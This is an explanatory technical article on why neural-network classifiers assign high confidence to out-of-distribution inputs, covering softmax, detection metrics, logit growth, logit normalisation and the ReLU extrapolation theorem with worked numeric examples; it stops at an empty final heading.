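# Why classifiers are confident about unfamiliar inputs, and how energy landscapes show it

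## Classifiers, confidence, unfamiliar inputs and energy

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into a fixed list of classes. Most modern classifiers are neural networks, which are layers of simple units whose connection strengths (the weights) are learned from examples that people have labelled. The network outputs a class and a probability, which engineers often use to judge how much to trust the result. But the probability can be close to 1 even when the input belongs to none of the classes.

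In *Safer Classification by Synthesis*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2017) trained a standard image network on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. They then mixed MNIST test digits with 31,460 handwritten characters from 50 alphabets, after removing characters that a person might read as digits. The network gave 5,644 images a probability of 1, to the precision of the computer's arithmetic, and 343 of those were not digits. Those 343 are only about 1% of the added characters, but no probability cutoff can exclude them, because a cutoff can't be set above 1.

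### From logits to confidence

The last layer of such a network produces one raw score per class, called a logit. A function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total:

p(k | x) = exp(z_k) / (exp(z_1) + … + exp(z_K))

Here x is the input, z_k is the logit for class k, and K is the number of classes. Confidence means the largest of these probabilities. Many papers call it the maximum softmax probability.

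If a classifier gives a photograph logits of 2, 1 and 0 for cat, dog and horse, the exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1.00, which add up to 11.11. The probabilities are therefore 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, and the confidence is 0.67. Multiplying every logit by four gives 8, 4 and 0, which keeps the ranking the same but raises the confidence to 0.98. Large logits with large gaps between them are enough to produce high confidence.

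If the classifier is given a photograph of a truck, the three probabilities still add up to 1, so its confidence cannot fall below one third, and it equals one third only if all three logits are equal. Chen, Xiao and Fang (2026) describe softmax confidence in *Evidence-Guided Unknown Rejection for High-Confidence Near-Known Unknowns* as "a relative score over the known label set", so a truck can score higher as a cat than as a dog or a horse without looking much like a cat.

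Training usually minimises the cross-entropy loss, which for one example is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the classifier assigns to the correct label. With the logits 2, 1 and 0, the loss is 0.41 if the animal is a cat and 2.41 if it is a horse. An optimiser adjusts the weights in small steps to reduce the average loss over the training set.

The result is a discriminative model, which models p(y|x), the probability of a label y given an input x, but doesn't explicitly estimate how common inputs like x are. A generative model does, either as p(x) alone or as part of the joint probability p(x, y), which equals p(y|x) times p(x). In principle this solves the problem with the truck, since a tiny p(x) would be a reason to disregard p(y|x). But Elflein (2021), in *Out-of-distribution Detection with Energy-based Models*, recounts earlier findings that normalising flows, a family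 of generative models, assigned higher likelihood to some foreign datasets than to the kind of data they were trained on.

### What counts as out-of-distribution

Unfamiliar inputs are usually called out-of-distribution, or OOD. *Optimal Transport-Induced Samples against Out-of-Distribution Overconfidence* (2026) defines OOD inputs as the set of all candidate inputs minus the in-distribution ones. Real data seldom have such a sharp boundary, so it is more useful to call an input OOD if the process behind the training data would never or almost never produce it. This looser definition covers a huge variety of inputs, including at least three kinds that behave differently enough to treat separately.

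Some inputs lie far from all the training data. A measurement with no upper limit can be a hundred times larger than anything in the training set. But each pixel in an image has a minimum and a maximum value, which limits how far an image can be from the training data.

An image whose pixels are chosen at random within that permitted range is noise. Each pixel value is allowed, but no camera would record such an image from the world. Spigler (2017), in *Denoising Autoencoders for Overgeneralization in Neural Networks*, points out that the chance of drawing a recognisable picture this way is negligible, so nearly all possible images are noise. A classifier nevertheless divides the whole space of images among its classes. In Spigler's example, a simple classifier that had learned only the digits 0 and 6 labelled a noise-like picture as a 0.

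The same classifier labelled a 9 as a 6. A 9 is a natural input whose class is missing from the list, and this kind of unfamiliar input probably matters most in practice. ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, has harder cases. The usual 1,000-class version includes triceratops but not T-Rex. In *Natural Adversarial Examples*, Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019) searched images from ImageNet classes outside the 1,000, kept those that a standard network classified with high confidence, and picked out 2,000 clear ones by hand. Because they selected for high confidence, the collection shows that such photographs exist but not how common they are.

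Researchers also use the terms "near-OOD" and "far-OOD", which are easy to confuse with distance in the first sense. *COOkeD* (2025) uses "near-OOD" for images that differ from the training data only in their classes, and "far-OOD" for images that also differ in lighting, style or quality. A far-OOD test set can therefore consist of ordinary photographs with ordinary pixel values. Whether a dataset counts as near or far also depends on the training set. In *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025) grouped datasets by their distance from the training images, which they measured with CLIP, a model that relates images to text. SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, was at middle distance from one training set and far from another.

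### Miscalibration and adversarial examples

High confidence on OOD inputs, or overconfidence for short, is easily confused with miscalibration. A classifier is well calibrated if its probabilities match frequencies. For example, it should be right on about 80% of the inputs where its confidence is 0.8. People check this on familiar inputs, so the check doesn't cover the rest of the input space.

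Grefsrud, Buanes and Blaser (2025), in *Calibrated and uncertain?*, show that a classifier can be well calibrated near its training data and still be very confident far from it. They generated two datasets of points in a plane, each with two classes scattered around the origin, the second class typically farther out than the first. They tested six learning methods, four of them based on neural networks, and all were fairly well calibrated where the data were dense. The researchers then tried points 700 to 1,000 units from the origin, far beyond nearly all the training points, which lay within about 60. The neural methods gave the second class a probability of about 1 there, except for one method whose estimates fluctuated around 0.9 on one dataset. A Gaussian process, a classical statistical method, stayed near 0.5.

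Because the data came from known formulas, we can check whether the networks were right. In one dataset, the second class really is overwhelmingly more likely at that distance. In the other, the density of the first class falls more slowly and exceeds that of the second again beyond a radius of about 63, so the near-certain label at 700 is wrong. Hardly any training points lie beyond that crossover, so the training data gave almost no evidence to distinguish the two cases, and the networks produced the same extreme probability in both.

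Researchers still disagree about whether neural networks are calibrated even on familiar inputs, and Grefsrud and colleagues cite studies on both sides. Recalibrating a classifier changes what its scores mean on familiar data, but that alone would not show that an unknown bird belongs to the highest-scoring class.

Adversarial examples are also related to OOD inputs. An attacker designs them to cause a mistake, typically by changing a real image so slightly that nobody can see the difference. In a well-known case, a classifier labelled a picture of a lion "library" after an imperceptible change. The altered picture still shows a lion and is almost identical to a real photograph, but the change moves it across a nearby boundary between classes. An OOD input can occur without an attacker and need not be close to a real photograph. The categories overlap, since someone can also search for an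 OOD input that the classifier labels with high confidence. Terminology also varies, and the survey *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) classifies adversarial examples as shifts in the inputs rather than as the arrival of new classes.

### Scoring a detector

An OOD detector gives each input a score and rejects inputs whose scores fall on the wrong side of a threshold. The score can be the classifier's confidence. Research in this field commonly uses two measures of how well a detector works.

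AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen familiar input scores as more familiar than a randomly chosen OOD one. Suppose three familiar images have confidences of 0.99, 0.95 and 0.70, and two OOD images have 0.97 and 0.60. The familiar image has the higher confidence in four of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 4/6, or about 0.67. Random scores give an AUROC of 0.5 on average, and perfect separation gives 1.

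FPR95 is the share of OOD inputs accepted at the threshold that accepts 95% of familiar inputs, so lower is better. If that threshold accepts 95 of 100 familiar images and 60 of 200 OOD images, the FPR95 is 0.30.

A detector can have a respectable AUROC and a very poor FPR95. Chen and colleagues trained a classifier on 100 bird species and tested it on 100 others. Using confidence to detect the unfamiliar species gave an AUROC of 0.852 but an FPR95 of 0.824, meaning that a threshold loose enough to accept 95% of the known birds also accepted about 82% of the unknown ones.

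### The early observations

*Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2014) gave the first widely noticed demonstration that classifiers can be confident about unfamiliar inputs. The researchers started with random images, repeatedly mutated them, and kept those that raised a network's confidence in some class. For each of the ten digits, fewer than 50 generations produced static that a digit classifier labelled as that digit with at least 99.99% confidence. An ImageNet classifier was harder to fool with static. After 20,000 generations, the median confidence was about 22%, though 45 classes had images at 99% or more. With an image encoding that favours regular patterns, the median reached 88% in 5,000 generations.

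The patterned images shared some features with the classes they were assigned to. The "baseball" had red stitching on a white background and the "starfish" had the orange of the animal and the blue of water, but nobody would have recognised either without the label. An image needed only the features that distinguish its class from the others. Nguyen and colleagues' leading hypothesis was that a discriminative model divides the input space into regions far larger than the areas real examples occupy, so an image can be deep inside a class's region and still be far from any member of the class.

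They also tried to fix the problem by adding the fooling images to the training set as a separate class. For the digit classifier, fifteen rounds of this didn't help, because evolution kept producing new fooling images. For ImageNet, one round cut the median confidence from 88% to 12%. They suspected that evolved patterns are easier to tell from photographs than from digits.

All of these images came from a search for high confidence, but classifiers can also be confident about unfamiliar inputs that nobody has optimised. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) reports that a digit classifier had an average confidence of 91% on random noise and 92% on letters in printed typefaces. These numbers make no sense as probabilities of being right, since neither noise nor a letter is a digit.

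More surprisingly, their paper found that confidence could still be used to detect unfamiliar inputs. The AUROC was 0.90 for the noise and 0.85 for the printed letters, because real digits usually scored even higher. The level of confidence was misleading, but its ranking helped separate digits from unfamiliar inputs, even though the model had no estimate of p(x). The survey *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) credits this work with coining the term "out-of-distribution detection".

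Confidence remains the standard point of comparison. *A Canary in the Neural Mine* (Shin and Kim, 2026) still treats it as the canonical baseline for the related task of predicting a classifier's errors. As an OOD detector, it works well on small datasets but, according to Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, less well at the scale of ImageNet. This is probably because ImageNet has many similar classes, and a classifier can spread its probability over several of them even when the photograph is familiar.

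Stronger networks have not solved the problem either. Chen and colleagues replaced an older network, ResNet-50, with the more capable DINOv2 in a classifier of aircraft types. The share of known aircraft that the classifier accepted and labelled correctly rose from 10% to 50%. Among unknown aircraft with a confidence of at least 0.9, the share that a confidence threshold failed to reject also rose, from 48% to 87%.

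### Energy as height on a map

Unlike confidence, which compares classes with each other, an energy function scores the input itself. It assigns each input a single number, low for inputs compatible with the model and high for incompatible ones. It can also score an input together with a label, so that a cat photograph paired with "cat" has lower energy than the same photograph paired with "horse". An ordinary classifier already provides an energy for the input alone, called the free energy, which is minus the logarithm of the sum of the exponentiated logits.

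An energy landscape is easiest to picture when each input consists of two numbers, such as the length and weight of a fish. On a map with length along one edge and weight along the other, every point is a conceivable fish, and the height of the ground is its energy. In a good model of fish, real fish lie along the floor of a valley, while a two-metre fish that weighs ten grams lies on high ground. A species classifier would divide the whole map into regions labelled by species, so it would assign a species even to the impossible fish.

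Spigler illustrated something close to this with training data that formed three thin rings in a plane, one per class. An ordinary classifier divided the entire plane into three territories. Spigler then added a network that learned to restore corrupted inputs. Its reconstruction error can be treated as an energy that is small on the training data and larger elsewhere. Scaling down the classifier's outputs wherever this error was large shrank the territories to roughly the rings. However, the error is also small where the data are locally sparsest, so low energy does not always mean that an input is familiar. Spigler had to add a term for the curvature to remove these false valleys.

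For digit images of 28 by 28 pixels, the energy landscape has 784 dimensions, so any drawing of it shows a two-dimensional slice. Moving across it changes the input while the network's weights stay fixed. It differs from the loss landscape that often appears in writing about neural networks, where each point is a setting of the weights, the height is the training loss, and training moves downhill.

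## What training on labels leaves undetermined

A classifier's training loss depends only on the probabilities that the classifier gives to the correct labels of the training examples. It contains no term for how common an input is. More data and better optimisation don't remove the problem, because even a perfect classifier, one that gives the exact p(y|x) for every x, can be certain about an input that would almost never occur.

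### Certainty about an implausible input

Suppose each input is a single number x, and there are two equally common classes, A and B. In each class x follows a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve) with a variance of 1, centred on −1 for A and on +1 for B. The density of a class at x, meaning how thickly its members lie around that value, is proportional to exp(−(x − m)²/2), where m is the centre. Because the classes are equally common, the odds of B against A are the ratio of the two densities, and the logarithm of those odds is

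log p(B|x) − log p(A|x) = (x + 1)²/2 − (x − 1)²/2 = 2x

The squared terms cancel, which leaves a straight line that rises without limit.

| x | Probability of B | Density of inputs, p(x) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.24 |
| 1 | 0.88 | 0.23 |
| 3 | 0.998 | 0.027 |
| 10 | 1 − 2 × 10⁻⁹ | 5 × 10⁻¹⁹ |

At x = 10 the correct answer is B with near certainty, although the process would almost never produce such an input.

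In this example, confidence ranks the inputs in exactly the wrong order, because it rises as x moves away from 0 in either direction, while the density falls. A detector that rejected low-confidence inputs would reject the most ordinary ones, those near 0, and accept x = 10. Confidence does much better on images, as Hendrycks and Gimpel found with their digit classifier, but a correct p(y|x) does not guarantee this.

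The same classifier can also be the right one for very different data. If the log-odds stay at 2x but the inputs are spread evenly between −20 and 20, x = 10 is as likely as any other value in that range, yet the best possible classifier is the same function of x as before. Nobody could tell from the classifier's probabilities which of the two kinds of data it came from.

### Whether to call this overconfidence

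If every input comes from either A or B, the classifier's answer at x = 10 is correct. Inputs that large are extremely rare, but nearly all of them belong to B. The classifier had to divide all its probability between A and B because it had no "none of these" option.

Allowing for even a small chance of another source changes the result at x = 10. Suppose one input in a million comes from a faulty sensor that produces values spread evenly between −50 and 50. The fault contributes a density of 10⁻⁶ × 0.01 = 10⁻⁸ everywhere in that range. At x = 10 this is about 20 billion times the density from A and B together, so the input almost certainly comes from the fault. At x = 1 the fault accounts for only about one input in 20 million, and the original answer barely changes.

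The calculation also assumes that we know the classes stay Gaussian far from their centres. A classifier learns only from samples, and we would expect fewer than one of 10,000 training inputs to lie more than 5 units from zero. Grefsrud and colleagues discuss a simple estimator that shows the effect of missing data. If S of the N observations near some point belong to class B, the estimated probability of B is (S + c)/(N + 2c), where c is the strength of a prior assumption that both classes are equally likely. With c = 1, the estimate is 0.5 with no observations and two thirds after a single observation of B. As c shrinks towards zero, the estimate after that single observation approaches 1. The certainty of their neural networks far from the training data resembles the estimator's behaviour with c at zero, though the researchers warn against putting much trust in an interpretation made after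 the fact.

In another test, both classes had the same distribution, so the true probability was 0.5 everywhere. Far from the data, the predictions of three of the four neural methods still varied greatly with direction, even though the labels did not depend on the inputs.

"Overconfidence" is a fair word when someone reads the classifier's output probability as the chance that the label is right for any input. But the word doesn't imply that the classifier has estimated p(y|x) badly.

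### Features that do not separate the classes

Real inputs have many features, and a classifier needs only those that help to tell its classes apart. Call the number from the Gaussian example u, and add a second measurement v that has the same distribution in both classes and is independent of u. The density of each class is now its density for u times the shared density for v. When we divide one by the other, the shared factor cancels:

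p(B|u, v) / p(A|u, v) = [p(u|B) p(v)] / [p(u|A) p(v)] = p(u|B) / p(u|A)

The log-odds are still 2u. If v normally varies by about 1 around zero, the perfect classifier gives the same confidence, 0.998, to a plausible input with u = 3 and v = 0 and to an extremely implausible one with u = 3 and v = 1,000.

Each training example changes the weight on v by an amount proportional to the classifier's error on that example times the value of v. Since v is unrelated to the label, these changes mostly cancel, and the weight stays near zero. With finite data, though, it will rarely be exactly zero, and a leftover weight of only 0.01 adds 10 to the log-odds when v is 1,000. This raises the total to 16 and the confidence to 0.9999999. If the leftover weight is −0.01, the total is −4, and the classifier chooses the other class with a confidence of 0.98. Confidence is high in both cases, even though the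 value of v is absurd.

In a deep network, nobody specifies u and v in advance. Each layer computes features from the one before, and the last layer turns the final set into logits. Cross-entropy neither rewards nor penalizes the network for preserving information about v through these layers. How much of that information survives depends on the architecture, the initial weights and the other classes in the training set.

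### The case against classifiers as detectors

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025; extended from an ICML position paper) uses this argument against a whole branch of OOD research. In its best-known example, a classifier trained only to tell cats from dogs may label an airplane with high confidence if the picture contains features that distinguish cats from dogs. Li and colleagues argue that training a model only to separate cats from dogs doesn't require it to learn how airplanes differ from both, even if that difference is easy to learn.

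Detectors that rely on a classifier mostly use its features or its logits. A feature-based detector measures how far an input's features are from those of the training data. A logit-based detector usually measures how uncertain the classifier is about the label, most simply by its confidence. Li and colleagues argue that neither quantity measures whether an input comes from a different distribution.

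A network trained on airplanes, cats and trucks from CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, shows how features can fail. It classified 95% of test images correctly. When it was given dogs, their features overlapped almost entirely with those of the cats, because the network had never needed to learn what distinguishes a dog from a cat, which is the ignored v in this case. A detector based on Mahalanobis distance, which is the distance to the nearest class centre relative to the spread of the training features, had an AUROC of 0.537, where chance is 0.5.

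Features lose less information when the model is trained on more classes. Li and colleagues estimated how much remains by training a linear classifier to separate familiar from OOD images using their features, although a real detector would not have the OOD images to train on. They treat the classifier's remaining error as irreducible, but a nonlinear classifier might do better. With features from a large DINOv2 model pretrained on internet-scale data, the linear classifier's AUROC was a little over 0.05 short of perfect on ImageNet-OOD, a collection of photographs from classes outside ImageNet's usual 1,000. The best ordinary detector did considerably worse, so the features held useful information that it did not use.

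It is hard to know which features to look at. Li and colleagues used OOD images to pick out the most informative directions in the features of four ImageNet networks, which raised the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance by more than ten percentage points on average. But for one of the networks, the directions that worked best for ImageNet-OOD made the detector worse at recognising textures and photographs of wildlife. An engineer who doesn't know what kind of unfamiliar input to expect has no reliable way to choose the directions.

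Uncertainty about the label has a different weakness, which is that it can be high for familiar inputs. Many ImageNet photographs contain objects from several classes, so a classifier should be uncertain about their labels. When Li and colleagues used logit-based scores to distinguish only these photographs from ImageNet-OOD, the AUROC was only around 0.6. The classifiers were about as uncertain about pictures of striped textures as about ImageNet photographs, and detection was close to chance. Across 14 ImageNet models, the average FPR95 of the logit-based scores was above 0.60.

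They report even worse results for a language model that judges whether one sentence follows from another, with an FPR95 above 0.9 on two other datasets. That evidence is less convincing because one of the datasets, SNLI, uses the same three labels as the training data, so accepting its examples isn't clearly a mistake.

### Proposed repairs

The most direct fix is to add a class for "anything else". Nguyen and colleagues had mixed results when they did this with their fooling images, and Li and colleagues show why it is hard in general. They trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of everything else. The extra class worked for bottles and cans, which resemble cups, but failed for hamsters and mice, which are closer to the known classes. An "anything else" class needs examples similar to the inputs that will later turn up, and often nobody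 knows what those will be.

Another approach is to measure uncertainty about the model's weights, for example by training several networks and checking whether they disagree. Li and colleagues object that this uncertainty disappears as the training set grows. With unlimited familiar data, the weights would be almost fully determined and the networks would agree, yet unfamiliar inputs would still exist. In their small three-class experiment, more training data did make this kind of detector worse. Their argument depends on the assumption that enough familiar data determines the model's answers even far from that data, which is plausible for the single linear layer in their experiment but less certain for a whole deep network.

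By Bayes' rule, the odds that an input is OOD depend on the ratio of its density under the OOD process to its density under the familiar one. A generative model of p(x) estimates only the familiar density, so it is also not quite enough. In the example of the faulty sensor, the unfamiliar values were spread evenly, so ranking inputs by p(x) gave the same order as ranking them by this ratio. Li and colleagues give an example where the two rankings differ. Familiar inputs follow a Gaussian centred on 0, and OOD inputs follow one centred on 2, both with a variance of 1. The true p(x) is the same at −3 and 3, although 3 is far more likely to be OOD. Ranking by the true p(x) gives an AUROC of about 0.86. Ranking larger values as more suspicious gives 0.92, but this requires knowing on which side the OOD inputs lie.

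### Evidence on the other side

Classifiers often learn more than their task requires, which is the best reply to Li and colleagues. In *Open-Set Recognition*, Vaze, Han and colleagues (2021) found that how well a classifier recognises that an image belongs to none of its classes was highly correlated with its accuracy on the known classes. The relationship held across architectures and training losses, and on ImageNet. By improving the classifier's accuracy, they made a simple detector that uses only the largest logit perform as well as the best methods of the time. If training had no bearing on how classifiers respond to unfamiliar classes, it would be hard to explain why better classifiers were also better detectors.

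The correlation may not hold for every way of improving accuracy. *One Model, Many Behaviors* compares 56 ImageNet models that share the ResNet-50 architecture but use different training recipes. Its tests of 21 detectors on eight OOD datasets contradict the common assumption that higher accuracy implies better detection. Both findings can hold if a stronger architecture tends to preserve more features, while some training recipes raise accuracy in ways that don't help detection.

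Benchmark errors can also make detectors look worse than they are. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) describes a benchmark whose supposedly unfamiliar images included a class from the training set. Correcting this raised the AUROC from 0.326 to 0.911. But Li and colleagues used a different set of tests, and the paper presents its finding as a complement to theirs.

*Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* argues that a safety monitor should be judged by how well it discards incorrect predictions, rather than by how well it detects out-of-distribution inputs. Under that standard, the monitor need not reject a photo of a cat in strange light if the classifier still labels it correctly. The choice of standard makes little difference for an image from a new class, because every available label is wrong.

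The argument about ignored features therefore shows that training on labels doesn't guarantee detection, but it doesn't show how often detection will fail. A cat–dog classifier is close to the worst case because it needs so few features. A model with a thousand classes needs many more, and Li and colleagues themselves agree that extensive pretraining over many classes generally helps.

### Why the logits keep growing

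Confidence is so often extremely close to 1 partly because larger logits keep reducing the cross-entropy loss even after the classifier labels every training example correctly. Neither the Gaussian example nor the ignored features explain such extreme confidence.

The margin is the amount by which the correct logit exceeds a wrong one. In a two-class example with a margin of 2, the loss is log(1 + e⁻²) = 0.127 and the confidence is 0.88. Multiplying both logits by 5 raises the margin to 10, which cuts the loss to log(1 + e⁻¹⁰) = 0.00005 and raises the confidence to 0.99995. With more classes, the loss is log(1 + Σe⁻ᵐ), where the sum runs over the wrong classes and m is the margin over each. If all the margins are positive, multiplying the logits by any constant above 1 shrinks every term in the sum and so lowers the loss. A network can do this by scaling up the weights and biases of its last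 layer.

Misclassified training examples limit this growth. Suppose 100 training examples have a margin of 2 and one has a margin of −2, so the classifier gets it wrong. Scaling up the logits reduces the loss on the 100 but increases it on the one. The total loss is smallest when the margins are about 4.6 and −4.6. The classifier's confidence on every example is then 100/101, or about 0.99, which equals its accuracy on these examples. Without the misclassified example, a larger scale would always give a lower loss.

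Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, worked out what happens to linear classifiers in this situation. Their main theorem covers two classes that a linear classifier can separate perfectly, with training by gradient descent in sufficiently small steps of fixed size. The loss approaches zero, and the weights grow without limit. After t steps, the weight vector is

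w(t) = ŵ log t + ρ(t)

Here ŵ is the shortest weight vector that gives every training example a margin of at least 1, and ρ(t) is a remainder that stays bounded for almost all datasets.

Each training step is proportional to the remaining error, which shrinks roughly as e⁻ᵐ as the margin m grows, so m increases like log t, where t is the number of steps. If we ignore the remainder, the training examples closest to the boundary have a margin of about 6.9 after 1,000 steps and 13.8 after a million, and their confidence rises from about 0.999 to 0.999999.

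However, as the weights grow, their direction also moves very slowly towards that of ŵ, which separates the classes by the widest possible gap. The classifier can therefore keep improving long after its training loss is tiny. Soudry and colleagues point out that it can improve even while the loss on held-out data is rising. One reason is that each misclassified held-out example adds more to the loss as the logits grow, so the loss can rise even if the number of such examples is falling.

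The theorem extends to several classes, but to deep networks only in a restricted setting where a single layer of weights is trained. Still, *Mitigating Neural Network Overconfidence with Logit Normalization* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2022) reports similar growth in a deep network trained on CIFAR-10. The length of the logit vector (the square root of the sum of the squared logits) increased during training both for familiar images and for SVHN's house numbers, which the network had never seen.

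### Weight decay and early stopping

Weight decay adds a penalty on the squared size of the weights to the loss, so growth eventually increases the penalty more than it reduces the classification loss. For a single weight w and a single example whose margin equals w, with a penalty of λw²/2, growth stops when 1/(1 + eʷ) = λw. For λ = 0.0005, this happens at a margin of 5.8 and a confidence of 0.997. A penalty 20 times as strong reduces the margin to 3.4 but still leaves a confidence of 0.97. Even large changes in the penalty have a modest effect on the margin because the reduction in classification loss from further growth falls exponentially as the margin increases.

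Early stopping, which ends training before the loss has fully settled, limits growth in a similar way. Under the logarithmic law, halving the margin that a million steps would produce means stopping after only 1,000. Stopping that early also forgoes any improvement the remaining steps would have made to the direction of the weights.

In practice, ordinary amounts of weight decay don't prevent high confidence on unfamiliar inputs. Wei and colleagues used a weight decay of 0.0005, and the average length of the logit vector still reached 12.8 for CIFAR-10 images and 10.9 for house numbers. Grefsrud and colleagues varied the weight decay, learning rate and network size in experiments on points in a plane. Some settings gave less extreme probabilities far from the data, but those networks had learned poorly and did badly even on familiar test points.

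Scale also affects the level of confidence much more than the ranking of inputs. With two classes, multiplying all the logits by the same constant greater than 1 raises every confidence but leaves the inputs in the same order, so the AUROC doesn't change unless rounding creates ties. In the 32-bit arithmetic that networks often use, a margin of about 17 is enough for the probability to round to exactly 1. This may be how Wang and colleagues ended up with thousands of images tied at 1.

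### Logit normalisation

Wei and colleagues proposed removing the reward for larger logits. During training, their method divides the logit vector by its length and by a constant τ before computing the cross-entropy. Multiplying all the logits by 5 then has no effect on the loss, because the length also increases by a factor of 5. The network can reduce its loss only by changing the vector's direction.

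The constant τ is necessary because vectors of length 1 can't produce very confident probabilities. With ten classes and τ = 1, the loss can't fall below about 0.80, even when every label is correct. Wei and colleagues used τ = 0.04 for CIFAR-10, which makes the lower limit negligible.

After training, they computed confidence from the unnormalised logits. Averaged over six OOD datasets, the FPR95 fell from 0.495 with ordinary cross-entropy to 0.157, and the AUROC rose from 0.916 to 0.969. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 hardly changed. The gains were smaller on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, where the average FPR95 fell from 0.798 to 0.585. The FPR95 for photographs of places barely changed, from 0.811 to 0.802.

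The logit lengths help explain the improvement. With normalisation, the average length was 1.48 for CIFAR-10 images and 0.49 for house numbers. With ten classes, a vector of length 1.48 can give a confidence of at most about 0.35, and one of length 0.49 at most about 0.16. Both confidences are low, but they differ enough to separate the two groups.

Wei and colleagues also tried adding a penalty on the length of the logit vector. This shrank the logits almost as much, to 1.90 for familiar images and 1.74 for house numbers, but detection became worse than with ordinary cross-entropy, with an average FPR95 of 0.576. Detection depended on whether familiar inputs had noticeably larger logits than unfamiliar ones, so large logits alone don't explain the poor detection. The normalised loss doesn't require such a difference, since it ignores length, and the argument about growing logits doesn't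 explain why the difference appears.

The normalised network's confidence also can't be used as a probability until it is rescaled. On CIFAR-10, the average gap between its confidence and accuracy was 67 percentage points, compared with 3 for ordinary training, because its confidence was far too low for predictions that were mostly right. Dividing all the logits by a single constant, chosen on held-out data, reduced the gap to 0.4 points for the normalised network and 0.7 for the ordinary one.

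Ding, Liu and colleagues (2025) found further drawbacks of logit normalisation in *Enhancing Out-of-Distribution Detection with Extended Logit Normalization*. They observed that a network's features for OOD images tend to lie near the origin even after ordinary training, which would make their logits small. They argue that normalisation strengthens this tendency, and they found that it also squeezes the features into fewer directions. In their experiments it lowered accuracy slightly, for example from 77.3% to 76.3% on CIFAR-100.

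On the 1,000-class version of ImageNet, normalisation raised the AUROC for far-OOD images from 0.852 to 0.915 but lowered it for near-OOD images from 0.760 to 0.746. Ding and colleagues' version divides the logits by the average distance between an input's features and the boundaries separating its predicted class from the others. It scored 0.932 for far-OOD images and 0.769 for near-OOD images, the latter only 0.009 higher than ordinary training. On CIFAR-100, when they used confidence as the score, near-OOD detection remained slightly worse than with ordinary training.

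Normalisation can also be applied after training. *How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator* (2023) subtracts the average logit from each logit, then divides by a measure of the vector's length, in effect rescaling the logits separately for each input. It aims to identify likely mistakes so that the classifier can decline to answer. Unlike Wei and colleagues' method, this method discards the length when computing confidence, so it can't benefit when unfamiliar inputs have shorter logit vectors.

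If missing features are the main obstacle on near-OOD images, we would expect the weak results seen there. A network that represents dogs and cats almost identically will give them similar logits, whatever rule it uses to scale the logits.

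## Why confidence grows with distance from the data

The networks Grefsrud and colleagues tested were nearly certain about points hundreds of units from almost all their training data. Longer training makes a classifier's logits larger, but that alone doesn't explain this confidence, which comes from how a network's function continues beyond the data. In *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved that for a very common kind of network, confidence tends to 1 as almost any input moves away from the origin in a straight line.

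The theorem covers ReLU networks. A rectified linear unit, or ReLU, adds up its weighted inputs and a constant (the bias), then outputs the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise.

### The theorem step by step

For any particular input, each unit in a ReLU network is either on, passing its sum along, or off. As long as this on–off pattern stays the same, the network only multiplies by constants and adds, so every logit is a linear function of the input plus a constant:

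z_k(x) = v_k · x + a_k

Here v_k holds the slopes of the logit for class k, one for each coordinate of the input, and a_k is a constant. A network with N hidden units has at most 2^N on–off patterns, so it divides the input space into finitely many regions, each with its own slopes and constants. Every region is convex, so a straight line between any two points in it stays inside it. Networks with convolutions, skip connections and the usual kinds of pooling also have finitely many linear pieces, so the theorem covers most of the image networks of its time.

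Scaling an input x by a growing factor α moves the point αx along a ray from the origin. The ray cannot leave a region and later return to it, because the regions are convex and the stretch in between would have to lie inside the region too. Since there are finitely many regions, the ray must eventually enter one that it never leaves.

In that last region, the gap between the logits of classes k and j is

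z_k(αx) − z_j(αx) = α (v_k − v_j) · x + (a_k − a_j)

Let k be the class whose logit rises fastest along the ray. The gap between its logit and that of any other class is a positive number times α, plus a constant, so it grows without limit as α increases. The confidence in class k is 1/(1 + Σe^(−gap)), where the sum runs over the other classes. Every term in the sum shrinks to zero, so the confidence tends to 1.

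A network with one input x and one hidden unit is enough to show this. The unit outputs the larger of zero and x, and the logits of the two classes differ by half of that output. For positive x, the gap grows by 0.5 per unit of distance, so the confidence is 0.62 at x = 1, 0.92 at x = 5 and 0.99995 at x = 20. For negative x, the unit outputs zero, so the gap is zero and the confidence stays at 0.5 at any distance.

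The negative side shows why the theorem requires that no two classes have the same slopes in any region. When the unit is off, both classes have a slope of zero. More generally, if the two fastest-rising classes had the same slopes, the gap between them would stay fixed and the confidence would settle below 1. Two classes with different slopes can still tie along particular directions, but these are a vanishingly small share of all directions, so the theorem holds for "almost any" input. Hein and colleagues consider the condition very weak and find it hard to imagine a normally trained network violating it unless the output is constant.

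The theorem doesn't specify how far an input must move, and confidence may fall before it rises. It also doesn't establish whether the label is right. In the earlier example of two Gaussian classes, the correct log-odds were 2x, so linear growth was correct. Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (*Exactness at Inference*, 2026) point out that a ReLU network can extrapolate correctly when the true function is piecewise linear and all its bends lie within the training range. Such extrapolation failed on one of Grefsrud and colleagues' datasets, where the odds between the classes reversed just beyond nearly all the training points.

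### Why a temperature cannot help

One way to recalibrate a classifier is to divide all its logits by a constant, called the temperature. This also shrinks the gaps between logits, but a gap that grows without limit still does so after the division, so the proof works for every fixed temperature. In the example above, a temperature of 10 reduces the gap's growth from 0.5 to 0.05 per unit of distance, so the confidence reaches 0.99995 at a distance of 200 instead of 20.

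A rule that rejects low-confidence inputs fails because the network is highly confident about these inputs. Hein and colleagues conclude that nobody can rule out the problem without changing the network's architecture.

### Radial basis function networks

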